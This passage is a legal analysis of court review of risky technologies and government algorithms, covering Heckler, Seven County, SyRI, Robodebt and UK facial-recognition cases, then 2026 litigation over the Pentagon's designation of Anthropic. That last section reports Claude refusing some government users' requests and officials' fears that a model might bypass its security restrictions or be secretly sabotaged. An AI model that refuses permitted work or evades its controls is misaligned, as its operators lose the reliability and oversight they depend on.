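The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin, sued with others to stop an experiment with engineered bacteria, and a judge blocked it a week before it was due to start. In *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), Judge Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit upheld the part of the order that stopped the experiment. NIH had itself identified the spread of engineered organisms as a hazard in 1976, but its only recorded discussion of the hazard in this case was one sentence in the committee's minutes, copied almost word for word from the scientists' own proposal. According to that sentence, insects or wind might carry some bacteria away but few would survive, and nobody had asked what the survivors might do.

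Wright lifted the trial judge's ban on NIH approving any other release, because NIH might assess those experiments properly. The university argued that NEPA binds only federal agencies, but Wright held that a court could stop the university too, because the university could not lawfully proceed without valid federal approval.

Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but complained that the Foundation had ignored NIH's invitation to comment and then held up important research. He had a point about the comments, since they could have led NIH to fill the gap in its file much sooner. The scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987, without known harm. That does not show that the court was wrong to insist on an assessment, because even a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would almost always end harmlessly. The Foundation later challenged NIH's revised guidelines and lost because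 the judge found that new developments had not increased the risks, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989).

### *Seven County* and the narrowing of environmental review

In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Board's environmental impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long. Environmental groups and a Colorado county challenged the approval, and the D.C. Circuit cancelled it, ruling that the Board had not sufficiently studied the extra drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

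The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). All eight participating justices agreed on the result, and Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, described NEPA as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review*, 2025). Judges must defer substantially to the agency on what to study and in how much detail. An agency also need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is approving. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a court does not always have to cancel an approval while the agency repairs a defective environmental impact statement.

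Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on a narrower ground. They reasoned that the Board had no legal power to reject a railway because of what others would do with the oil, so it had no reason to study that. The difference could matter a great deal for AI, where most of the feared harm would come from how people use a model. On Sotomayor's reasoning, an agency with the power to refuse a model because of likely misuse would have to study misuse. The majority's rule is less clear, because a judge might treat misuse either as an effect of releasing the model or as separate conduct for which the agency is not responsible.

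A court would probably decide *Heckler* the same way today, because the spread of the bacteria was an effect of the experiment itself and NIH had barely considered it. But a few paragraphs from NIH might now be enough, where Wright would have wanted a careful study.

US rules on unlikely disasters had already weakened. From 1978, federal regulations required agencies to describe the worst case when they could not get the information they needed about a serious risk. In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality replaced this with a duty to consider low-probability catastrophes only where credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The Trump administration withdrew all the Council's regulations in 2025. The European Court of Human Rights moved the other way that year, setting out the duty to assess oil projects in *Greenpeace Nordic*.

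### Proportionality and the duty to protect life in Europe

European judges can often ask whether a measure was proportionate. They consider whether it serves an important enough aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would be enough, and whether the benefits justify the burden. This is a closer examination than *State Farm* allows, but it usually starts from a restriction on somebody's rights, so it suits challengers such as a company whose product the state has banned.

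In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. An EU court rejected the manufacturer's challenge in *Pfizer* (2002), holding that legislators need not wait for proof of harm but may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. A government that restricted a frontier model after worrying but inconclusive tests could rely on the same reasoning.

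People who think the state has done too little can rely, as Urgenda did, on the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In 1993 a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the Strasbourg court held Turkey responsible. That danger threatened one neighbourhood, whereas *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025) concerned decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste around Naples, in an area with about 2.9 million residents. The court found a breach of Article 2. A serious, genuine and ascertainable risk was enough, and claimants did not each have to prove that the waste had made them ill.

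That standard is much easier to meet than the D.C. Circuit's, which requires a substantial probability of harm to particular people. But Italian authorities had known about the pollution for years, while no government has comparable evidence of deaths from frontier models. The Court also refused to hear the associations that had joined the case, so it has not readily extended its *KlimaSeniorinnen* rule beyond climate change.

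Sulyok, in *Transforming the Rule of Law in Environmental and Climate Litigation*, argues that courts increasingly treat it as arbitrary for governments to harm future generations when they know the likely consequences. The argument depends on robust science, which exists for the climate. Sulyok mentions AI as another threat to future generations but does not analyze it.

### Fuller and Chayes

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, thought that some problems, which he called polycentric, do not belong in court, however able the judges are. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) compares them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. One of its examples is a collector who left her paintings to two museums in equal shares without saying which should get what. Whether a museum should have the Renoir depends on who gets the Cézanne, and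 the same is true of the rest of the collection. Courts work by letting the people affected present evidence and arguments, which is difficult when each possible answer affects different people.

A judge could not sensibly decide how much risk to accept from frontier models after hearing from only two parties. A stricter safety test might prevent a cyberattack, but it might also delay a tool that finds security flaws or push users towards a less careful developer.

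Abram Chayes had given a more hopeful account in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976). American judges were by then supervising the reform of segregated schools and overcrowded prisons. Chayes argued that judges had advantages in such cases because they are fairly well insulated from political pressure, the parties have strong reasons to find information, and people whom officials overlook can be heard.

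The Amchitka lawsuit supports Chayes on information, because it brought out warnings that the government had kept secret. The judges in *State Farm* and *Heckler* did not need to understand crash physics or microbiology to notice that an agency had ignored an obvious question, and they left the final decision to the agency. Fuller's objection is much weaker against rulings like these than against a court-run national energy policy of the kind the *Juliana* claimants wanted. Fuller himself accepted that nearly every dispute is polycentric to some degree.

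Judges on the D.C. Circuit disagreed in the 1970s about how to review agencies' technical decisions. David Bazelon thought that judges who did not understand the science should insist on open and thorough procedures, while Harold Leventhal thought they should learn enough to check the agency's reasoning. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), an earlier round of the nuclear waste dispute, the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot add procedures that the statutes do not require.

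Checking an agency's reasoning has drawbacks too. Officials who expect a lawsuit may write longer documents without making better decisions, and in Utah even 3,600 pages did not prevent a delay of more than three years. An agency can also decide first and look for reasons afterwards. But if judges had not checked the reasoning in *Heckler*, one copied sentence would have stood as the government's whole study of a hazard it had identified itself.

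### What exists for frontier AI

Congress has passed no general statute on the release of AI models, so no federal agency has a general duty to test a model before release. If an agency did make a reviewable decision to clear a model, it would have to give reasons. But judges use the statute the agency acted under to work out which factors it had to consider, and if that statute did not mention misuse, a safety group would struggle to show that misuse was one of them.

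NEPA is a poor substitute because a company's release of its own model is not a federal action, and voluntary testing by the government may not make it one. In *Heckler*, the trial judge refused to block NIH from approving experiments that private companies had submitted voluntarily, because he doubted that he had the power to do so. Kimball (1985), in *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria*, notes that NIH's guidelines did not bind private laboratories without federal money. Developers who voluntarily submit their models for government testing are in a similar position.

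NEPA also covers only effects on the physical environment. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that it did not require regulators to study the psychological harm to residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant of living with the risk of another accident. Job losses and political manipulation would probably fall outside the Act for a similar reason. A data centre that needs a federal permit is easier to challenge, but the agency would study its effects on things like air and water, not what the models trained there can do.

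The federal Constitution does not fill the gap either. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the state generally has no constitutional duty to protect people from private violence, even though social workers had strong reason to think a father was beating his small son. There is no American equivalent of the claim that residents near Naples won. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, but it binds companies, so nobody can use it to sue a federal agency for being too lax.

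Britain has no AI-specific statute either. Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, expects judicial review to fill some of the gaps between existing regimes. This is easier when the government itself uses AI, because there is a public decision to review. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the European Commission ignored a clear breach, challengers would have a legal rule to rely on, but the *Plaumann* test would prevent almost everyone from suing in the EU courts in Luxembourg.

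Congress could create a ground for review by requiring an impact assessment before an agency approves a frontier model, much as Smuha recommends for the EU. After *Seven County*, Congress would need to specify that the assessment covers what users may do with the model. Otherwise, the agency could argue that misuse is a separate project whose effects it need not assess.

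## Court challenges to government algorithms used on whole populations

An algorithm that the government runs is easier to challenge than a decision about a company's model, partly because laws on human rights, data protection and welfare benefits already apply to it. Since 2020, claimants in several countries have won challenges to such algorithms. Their main difficulties were proving that a system had affected them and finding out how it worked.

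### SyRI

SyRI was a Dutch program for finding people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. A 2013 law let officials link 17 categories of state data about people, such as their work, housing and debts, and use a risk model to pick out those worth investigating. Iwan-Sojka notes that officials mostly used it in "problem districts" with many vulnerable residents. They kept each risk report for two years and did not tell the person concerned.

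Several organisations sued, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, and a trade union federation joined them. Two writers, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, also sued, according to Leiden University's *Risk profiling Act SyRI off the table* (2020). The District Court in The Hague admitted the organisations under Article 3:305a, the rule that Urgenda had used. It refused to admit the writers because they could not point to any concrete sign that SyRI had processed their data. Hardly anyone could have met that test, because officials kept the reports secret from the people in them.

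On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI law breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that the government may use new technology against fraud, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy because SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (de Rechtspraak, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The government had refused to disclose the model's risk indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them. The judges therefore could not check whether the model worked or discriminated against poor neighbourhoods, and they counted this against the government. Requiring the claimants to prove that the model was flawed would have let the government protect it by keeping it secret.

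The ruling left the law without effect. According to the privacy group Privacy First, one of the claimants, Rotterdam and other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 because of the lawsuit, and the government did not appeal.

### Facial recognition in Wales and London

Live facial recognition cameras measure the faces of people who walk past and compare the measurements with a police watchlist. If nobody matches, the software deletes the measurements at once. The Law Gazette reported that Ed Bridges, from Cardiff, believed South Wales Police had scanned him while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. Like the Dutch writers, he could not prove it, because the software would have deleted his measurements, but the police did not dispute his standing.

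The force had scanned an estimated 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. Bridges lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal agreed with him on three points. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection assessment wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe anyone's right to privacy. The force had also never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, although its legal duty to consider equality required it to. The judges thought it understandable that the manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but held that this did not excuse the force from its own duty.

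Bridges lost on proportionality, and the court's reasoning is a problem for anyone complaining of widely spread harm. He asked the judges to weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. They held that the effect on each person was negligible and that a negligible harm does not become weightier because many people suffer it. On that reasoning, 5 million losses of 10 dollars weigh no more than one such loss. The judges also made an uneven comparison by weighing the benefits of policing to the whole public against the effect on one man.

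British judges did not rule on AI in public decisions again for more than five years, according to *AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon. The next case was also about live facial recognition. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on a Metropolitan Police watchlist. Officers doubted the match but questioned him anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson sued that May with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who often attends protests. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) record that the police accepted that both were victims under the Convention.

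Eleven days after the claim began, the police asked to pause it while they reviewed their policy. The new version, published in September 2024, removed some broad categories of people from the watchlists, including "victims" and "associates" of others on them, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*. The police also paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants challenged the new policy instead of the old one. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but the police had decided on a review two months before the claim began.

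On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. The claimants had argued only that the new policy left officers too free to decide where to use the cameras. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy allows officers to use them only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Officers must also consider how each operation affects people's rights, including the right to protest. The judges found these limits clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

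The claimants had offered calculations by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, to show that the police could use the cameras in almost any busy part of London. The judges refused to admit the calculations because a wide power is not necessarily arbitrary. A policy can cover most of a city and still hold officers to clear criteria. That is a good answer to the argument the claimants made, but people who object to mass scanning mainly worry about its scale. To raise that concern, the claimants would have had to argue that the policy was disproportionate. They did not, and the Court of Appeal's reasoning in *Bridges* would have made that argument hard to win.

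Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered, including one about racial bias. The claimants brought no claim under the equality duty, although Bridges had won on that ground.

Big Brother Watch says cameras scanned 4.2 million faces in London in a year. Police reported more than 3 million scans and 12 false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. That is about one false alert for every 250,000 scans, so very few people have a grievance as definite as Thompson's. Big Brother Watch was raising money for an appeal after the ruling. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), the police plan to put cameras in the West End by the end of 2026, after a trial in Croydon in which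 more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. It divided a person's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose someone is out of work for half the year, truthfully reports no income and receives benefits. In the other half they earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight. The program averages their earnings over the whole year, which gives 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those on benefits. The government then demands money back unless they can prove they didn't earn that amount in those fortnights.

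Tribunal decisions, press reports, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee's report all failed to stop the scheme (Fraser and Stardust 2025, *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*). In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, decided that debts calculated in this way had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, and kept sending demands to other people.

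Two people then sued in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. When Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the government cancelled her debt, which left the judge with nothing to decide. It refunded Deanna Amato, but her case continued. In November 2019 the government agreed to a court order declaring her debt invalid, because average income cannot show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Days earlier, the government had said it would stop raising debts based on averages alone.

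The law firm Gordon Legal had meanwhile begun a class action. Australian law lets one person sue on behalf of a group of at least seven whose claims arise from similar circumstances, and six people led this case for the rest. They sued for unjust enrichment (the government keeping money it had no right to) and negligence, rather than seeking judicial review. The government admitted that the debts had no proper legal basis, but argued that some people might have owed the money anyway.

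The parties settled before trial, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. The government agreed to repay more than 751 million Australian dollars, withdraw more than a billion dollars of debts, and pay 112 million dollars in compensation. Split among roughly 430,000 people, the compensation came to about 260 dollars each before legal costs.

In 2023 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported that before the scheme began, officials had received legal advice that it would need a change in the law. The claimants used the new evidence to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

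### Removing the system or paying its victims

Iwan-Sojka compared SyRI with Robodebt to examine how standing rules affect people harmed by algorithms. Under individual standing rules, claimants must show that the system affected them personally. A risk model groups people by shared characteristics, often in secret, so a person may be unable to say whether it affected them even when it plainly affected their neighbourhood. The Dutch organisations that challenged SyRI did not have to show this, and they succeeded in ending its use, but nobody received compensation for an investigation the model had triggered. The Australians affected by Robodebt got their money back, but only because each had a letter demanding a definite sum.

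Iwan-Sojka concludes that governments that automate their decisions need open rules on collective standing, along with organisations expert enough to use them. The argument is good, but two cases are limited evidence, and the Australian one partly counts against it. Amato sued alone over a single debt, and the government abandoned the method while her case was under way. Individual suits can end a system if it gives each victim a document to contest and the government cannot defend the method. They are much less useful against a system like SyRI, which operated out of public view.

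Claimants may also face less of a choice between stopping a system and winning compensation. The SyRI claimants sued under the old Dutch rule, which did not allow organisations to claim damages. Since the 2020 reform, an organisation can ask a Dutch court both to stop a system and to compensate the people it harmed, though it must meet stricter conditions.

### Kenya's digital identity scheme

In 2019 Kenya's government collected fingerprints, photographs and personal details from more than 36 million people for a single national database. It planned to give each person a number, the Huduma Namba, for dealing with the state. The database was not a risk model, but officials would have relied on it to decide who could get public services.

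The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority that has long struggled to get identity papers, joined two human rights bodies in challenging Kenya's national biometric ID scheme. They feared that people without the right documents would lose access to services. Kenya's constitution let them sue in the public interest, so they did not need a claimant who had already been refused services. In January 2020 the High Court struck out the power to collect DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes as unnecessary intrusions on privacy. It let the rest of the scheme continue only if the government first adopted proper regulations.

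The government began issuing cards that November. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law organisation, and the scholar Yash Pal Ghai challenged the decision in court because officials had not carried out the impact assessment that the Data Protection Act of 2019 requires for risky uses of personal data. The government argued that the Act did not apply because it had collected the data before the Act came into force. In October 2021 Justice Jairus Ngaah held that the Act applied, quashed the decision to issue the cards and ordered the government to carry out an assessment before issuing them.

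This is close to the right that Smuha wants for AI in Europe. The judge only had to find that the assessment was missing, without measuring the harm to 36 million people. The victory is limited, because a government can write the assessment and continue. Kenya's government introduced a similar scheme, Maisha Namba, in 2023, and the Katiba Institute sued again.

### Grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In 2025 two young staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, reviewed grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and culture. The President had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, inclusion" (DEI). The staff pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each grant related "at all to DEI". They adopted its answers and cancelled more than 1,400 grants, according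 to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026).

The chatbot flagged a whaling museum that hoped to be "inclusive". It also flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which a white militia killed Black Americans, because the event had affected Black civil rights. In May 2026 a federal court ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the grant cancellations were unconstitutional. Cancelling grants for their ideas violated the First Amendment's free speech protection, and cancelling them because they mentioned a race or sex violated the guarantee of equal protection. Plaintiffs seldom have difficulty establishing standing in such cases, because a scholar who loses a grant has lost money.

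The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided "context" for decisions that people made. The court answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the results, so the classifications were the government's. Officials therefore cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Ascher, a lawyer who writes about agencies' use of AI, adds that such direct evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare.

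The SyRI judges had no account of how the model chose people, whereas here the court had the question and the model's answers in plain English. An official who decides by instinct leaves no such record, so automation can sometimes make a government decision easier to challenge, provided the agency keeps the prompts and a court orders it to hand them over.

### What Australian litigators think lawsuits can do

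Fraser and Stardust interviewed 20 people in Australia, including barristers, solicitors, policy advisers, academics and consumer advocates. Almost all saw some role for lawsuits over automated decisions, and litigators were the most enthusiastic. A consumer advocate called litigation "the last stop", for use when other kinds of advocacy have failed, and Carney pointed out that it can't correct bad decisions that are lawful.

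Min Guo, a barrister for the Robodebt claimants, described the work as "retrofitting", meaning fitting old legal claims to harms that judges and legislators did not have in mind when they created them. One litigator had no human right to rely on when the government took phones from people in immigration detention, so he argued that officials cannot confiscate property without a statute that allows it. Several interviewees preferred claims that can end in damages, because law firms and commercial funders will pay for those. This explains why the Robodebt class action relied on unjust enrichment and negligence, and why cases about harms without a monetary value are hard to fund.

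Interviewees also valued lawsuits for their effects outside the courtroom. A single judgment can show an agency that a law applies, and even a defeat can be useful. The solicitor Lizzie O'Shea described how a Melbourne abortion clinic sued the city council for failing to stop harassment at its door. The clinic lost, but politicians could no longer say that the council was responsible, which cleared the way for a new law on safe access zones.

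They were more pessimistic about discrimination law. The technology law scholar Lyria Bennett Moses explained that this law assumes a bigoted human, so it is poorly suited to software that treats groups differently because of patterns in old data. Another litigator said that it was easier to prove a hospital negligent than racist, even where prejudice had caused the negligence. Fraser and Stardust conclude that the law handles definite losses to individuals much better than collective harm.

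The two researchers found their first interviewees through their own professional networks and the rest through recommendations, so the sample probably has a higher proportion of believers in public-interest litigation than the legal profession as a whole. The interviewees' doubts about such litigation are therefore stronger evidence than their enthusiasm. The Robodebt litigation returned a lot of money but produced no binding ruling on automated decisions, because the parties settled.

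### How well judicial review suits automated decisions

Sales thinks English judges already have many of the tools they need. If Parliament gives a decision to a particular official, that official normally can't delegate it to another person, and it is doubtful whether they can delegate it to a machine. Officials with discretion must also be willing to depart from a general policy in an unusual case. A program that decides every case by itself may break both rules. A program that only flags cases for human review is safer, provided that the reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to disagree. The DOGE staff, who adopted ChatGPT's answers wholesale, would probably have failed this test in England too.

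The practical obstacles are greater. A claimant usually has only three months from the decision to put together an arguable case, which is hard when only the public body knows how its software works. Sales suggests that judges extend the deadline in such cases, and that the public body's duty of candour should begin before the claim does. If there are signs of a systemic fault, judges could require the public body to explain it rather than the claimant to prove it. Sales (2024) goes further in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, saying that courts may have to presume a decision unlawful if nobody can explain the system behind it, and send it back for a human to decide.

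That presumption would make secrecy count against the side that can end it, much as the Dutch court did. It would also apply to accurate programs that nobody can explain. Sales cites research in which doctors read heart scans more accurately with AI, and a rule that discouraged public bodies from using such a tool could harm the public. Judges could limit this harm by accepting good evidence of a system's error rates where a full explanation is impossible.

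But English courts, and Sales himself, are wary of statistics. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held, in a judgment he co-wrote, that judges should ask whether a policy can operate lawfully, or whether it is clear from the outset that it will produce unlawful decisions in a material and identifiable number of cases. They should not ask whether it creates an "unacceptable risk" of unlawful decisions. If a program wrongly stopped benefits in 2% of a million cases, each of the 20,000 people affected could challenge their own decision, but a court would probably not say whether 2% is too many unless the errors came from a fault in the program's rules. The Administrative Court, which hears judicial reviews in England, also has no formal process for examining thousands of claims about the same software together. Sales suggests that it pick out pilot cases.

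Regular independent audits would give claimants evidence to use in court. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, proposes auditing public-sector AI systems while they are in use and letting auditors supply expert evidence for judicial review. It argues that individuals should not have to find and challenge unlawful systems themselves. An audit would have helped the SyRI claimants, who could not see the model. It might have done less for Thompson and Carlo, whose judges ruled the expert calculations before them irrelevant.

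## Lawsuits over United States executive decisions on frontier models in 2026

People who challenge a government algorithm can sometimes show a judge a letter demanding money, but most people whom a company's frontier model might harm have nothing comparable to show when the government makes a decision about that model. The Trump administration made several such decisions in 2026, and the lawsuits over them came mostly from people with interests other than avoiding those harms.

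### The decisions

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. Hegseth replied that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised these concerns. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

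Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced his ban on contractors. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, a 2010 provision on military purchasing and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. AP (2026) reported that the government had previously used the 2010 provision against foreign adversaries.

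The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, better known as Executive Order 14409, followed on 2 June. Trump gave several departments 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary framework. The test measures a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can

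- ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. He also included a standard clause stating that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

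On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials said the models might bypass their own security restrictions, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. They lifted the directive a few weeks later, after agreeing on guardrails with Anthropic.

The 60 days ran out on 1 August, when the White House says it finalised the framework, but it has not published the text. Allen (2026) complained a month later in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials had described the framework only in general terms and had not disclosed which companies were taking part or what law it relied on.

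### Anthropic's case in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so the company filed that part of the dispute there and the rest in a trial court in San Francisco.

On 26 March Judge Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the bans and the designation under the 2010 provision. Her order restored the situation as it was before 27 February but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. She delayed it for a week to give the government time to appeal. The government appealed but never asked for an emergency suspension of the order, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

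The government then had to produce the file behind its decisions. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote it on the Monday after Hegseth's Friday announcement.

Michael mainly worried that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that there was a risk that Anthropic would secretly "poison" a later version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and defended its contract terms in public.

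On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. Trump and Hegseth had announced the bans a day after Amodei's public refusal, and both attacked the company's ideology. Lin did not believe the government's argument that it would have assessed the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. The same restrictions had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a high security clearance. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

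Lin also held that the government should have let Anthropic see and answer the allegations before the company lost the right to compete for federal work. She relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier about Hesai, which the government had labelled a Chinese military company. A chance to reply could have made a difference, because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to Claude.

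The designation failed under the 2010 provision too. Congress had defined a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering hidden tampering, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had also declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the file contained no discussion of alternatives. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael had written it.

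Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary under the *State Farm* test because the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Hegseth had announced the designation before his officials wrote down the reasons for it, and those reasons changed during the lawsuit.

Anthropic won on other grounds but lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. As in *Dalton v. Specter*, a breach of a statute was not enough to establish that. Anthropic also lost some of its claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps or none at all. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose another AI supplier. It could therefore buy a model without Anthropic's two restrictions, and the judgment would not protect the people whom the military then used that model to watch.

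### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

By contrast, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act in an order of 8 April, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They weighed the harm to each side without deciding who was likely to win. Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but the judges thought this mattered less than the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

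On 3 June, the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision after Anthropic asked it to reconsider. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed a second petition as a precaution. The court joined it to the first.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Its ruling differs from Lin's partly because the statutes differ. According to the National Law Review, the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks.

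The majority also thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry. Claude had refused some government users' requests, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas reasoned that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

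Lin had considered similar refusals and thought them minor. They happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation, but a commander might reasonably want more than an assurance given afterward.

The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. That is a plausible reason for keeping Claude out of military work, but it does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency should stop using it. Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban, but she found that the designation itself was retaliation too, so the courts reached opposite conclusions about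 the motives for closely related decisions Hegseth made on the same day.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. The majority's definition seems to cover frontier developers other than Anthropic, since they too train their models to refuse some requests. Their protection would then depend mainly on whether the Secretary judges the risk serious enough to act on.

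The Pentagon's need for reliable systems is a strong argument for switching to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a weaker one for a security designation. The Pentagon told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum, however, and Lin noted that the ordinary rules appear to cover subcontractors.

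In practice, the later ruling does Anthropic great damage despite its win in California. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only once. Contractors still cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work, though they can use it for other customers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case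 Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, on the limited evidence that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A customer sues over the export directive

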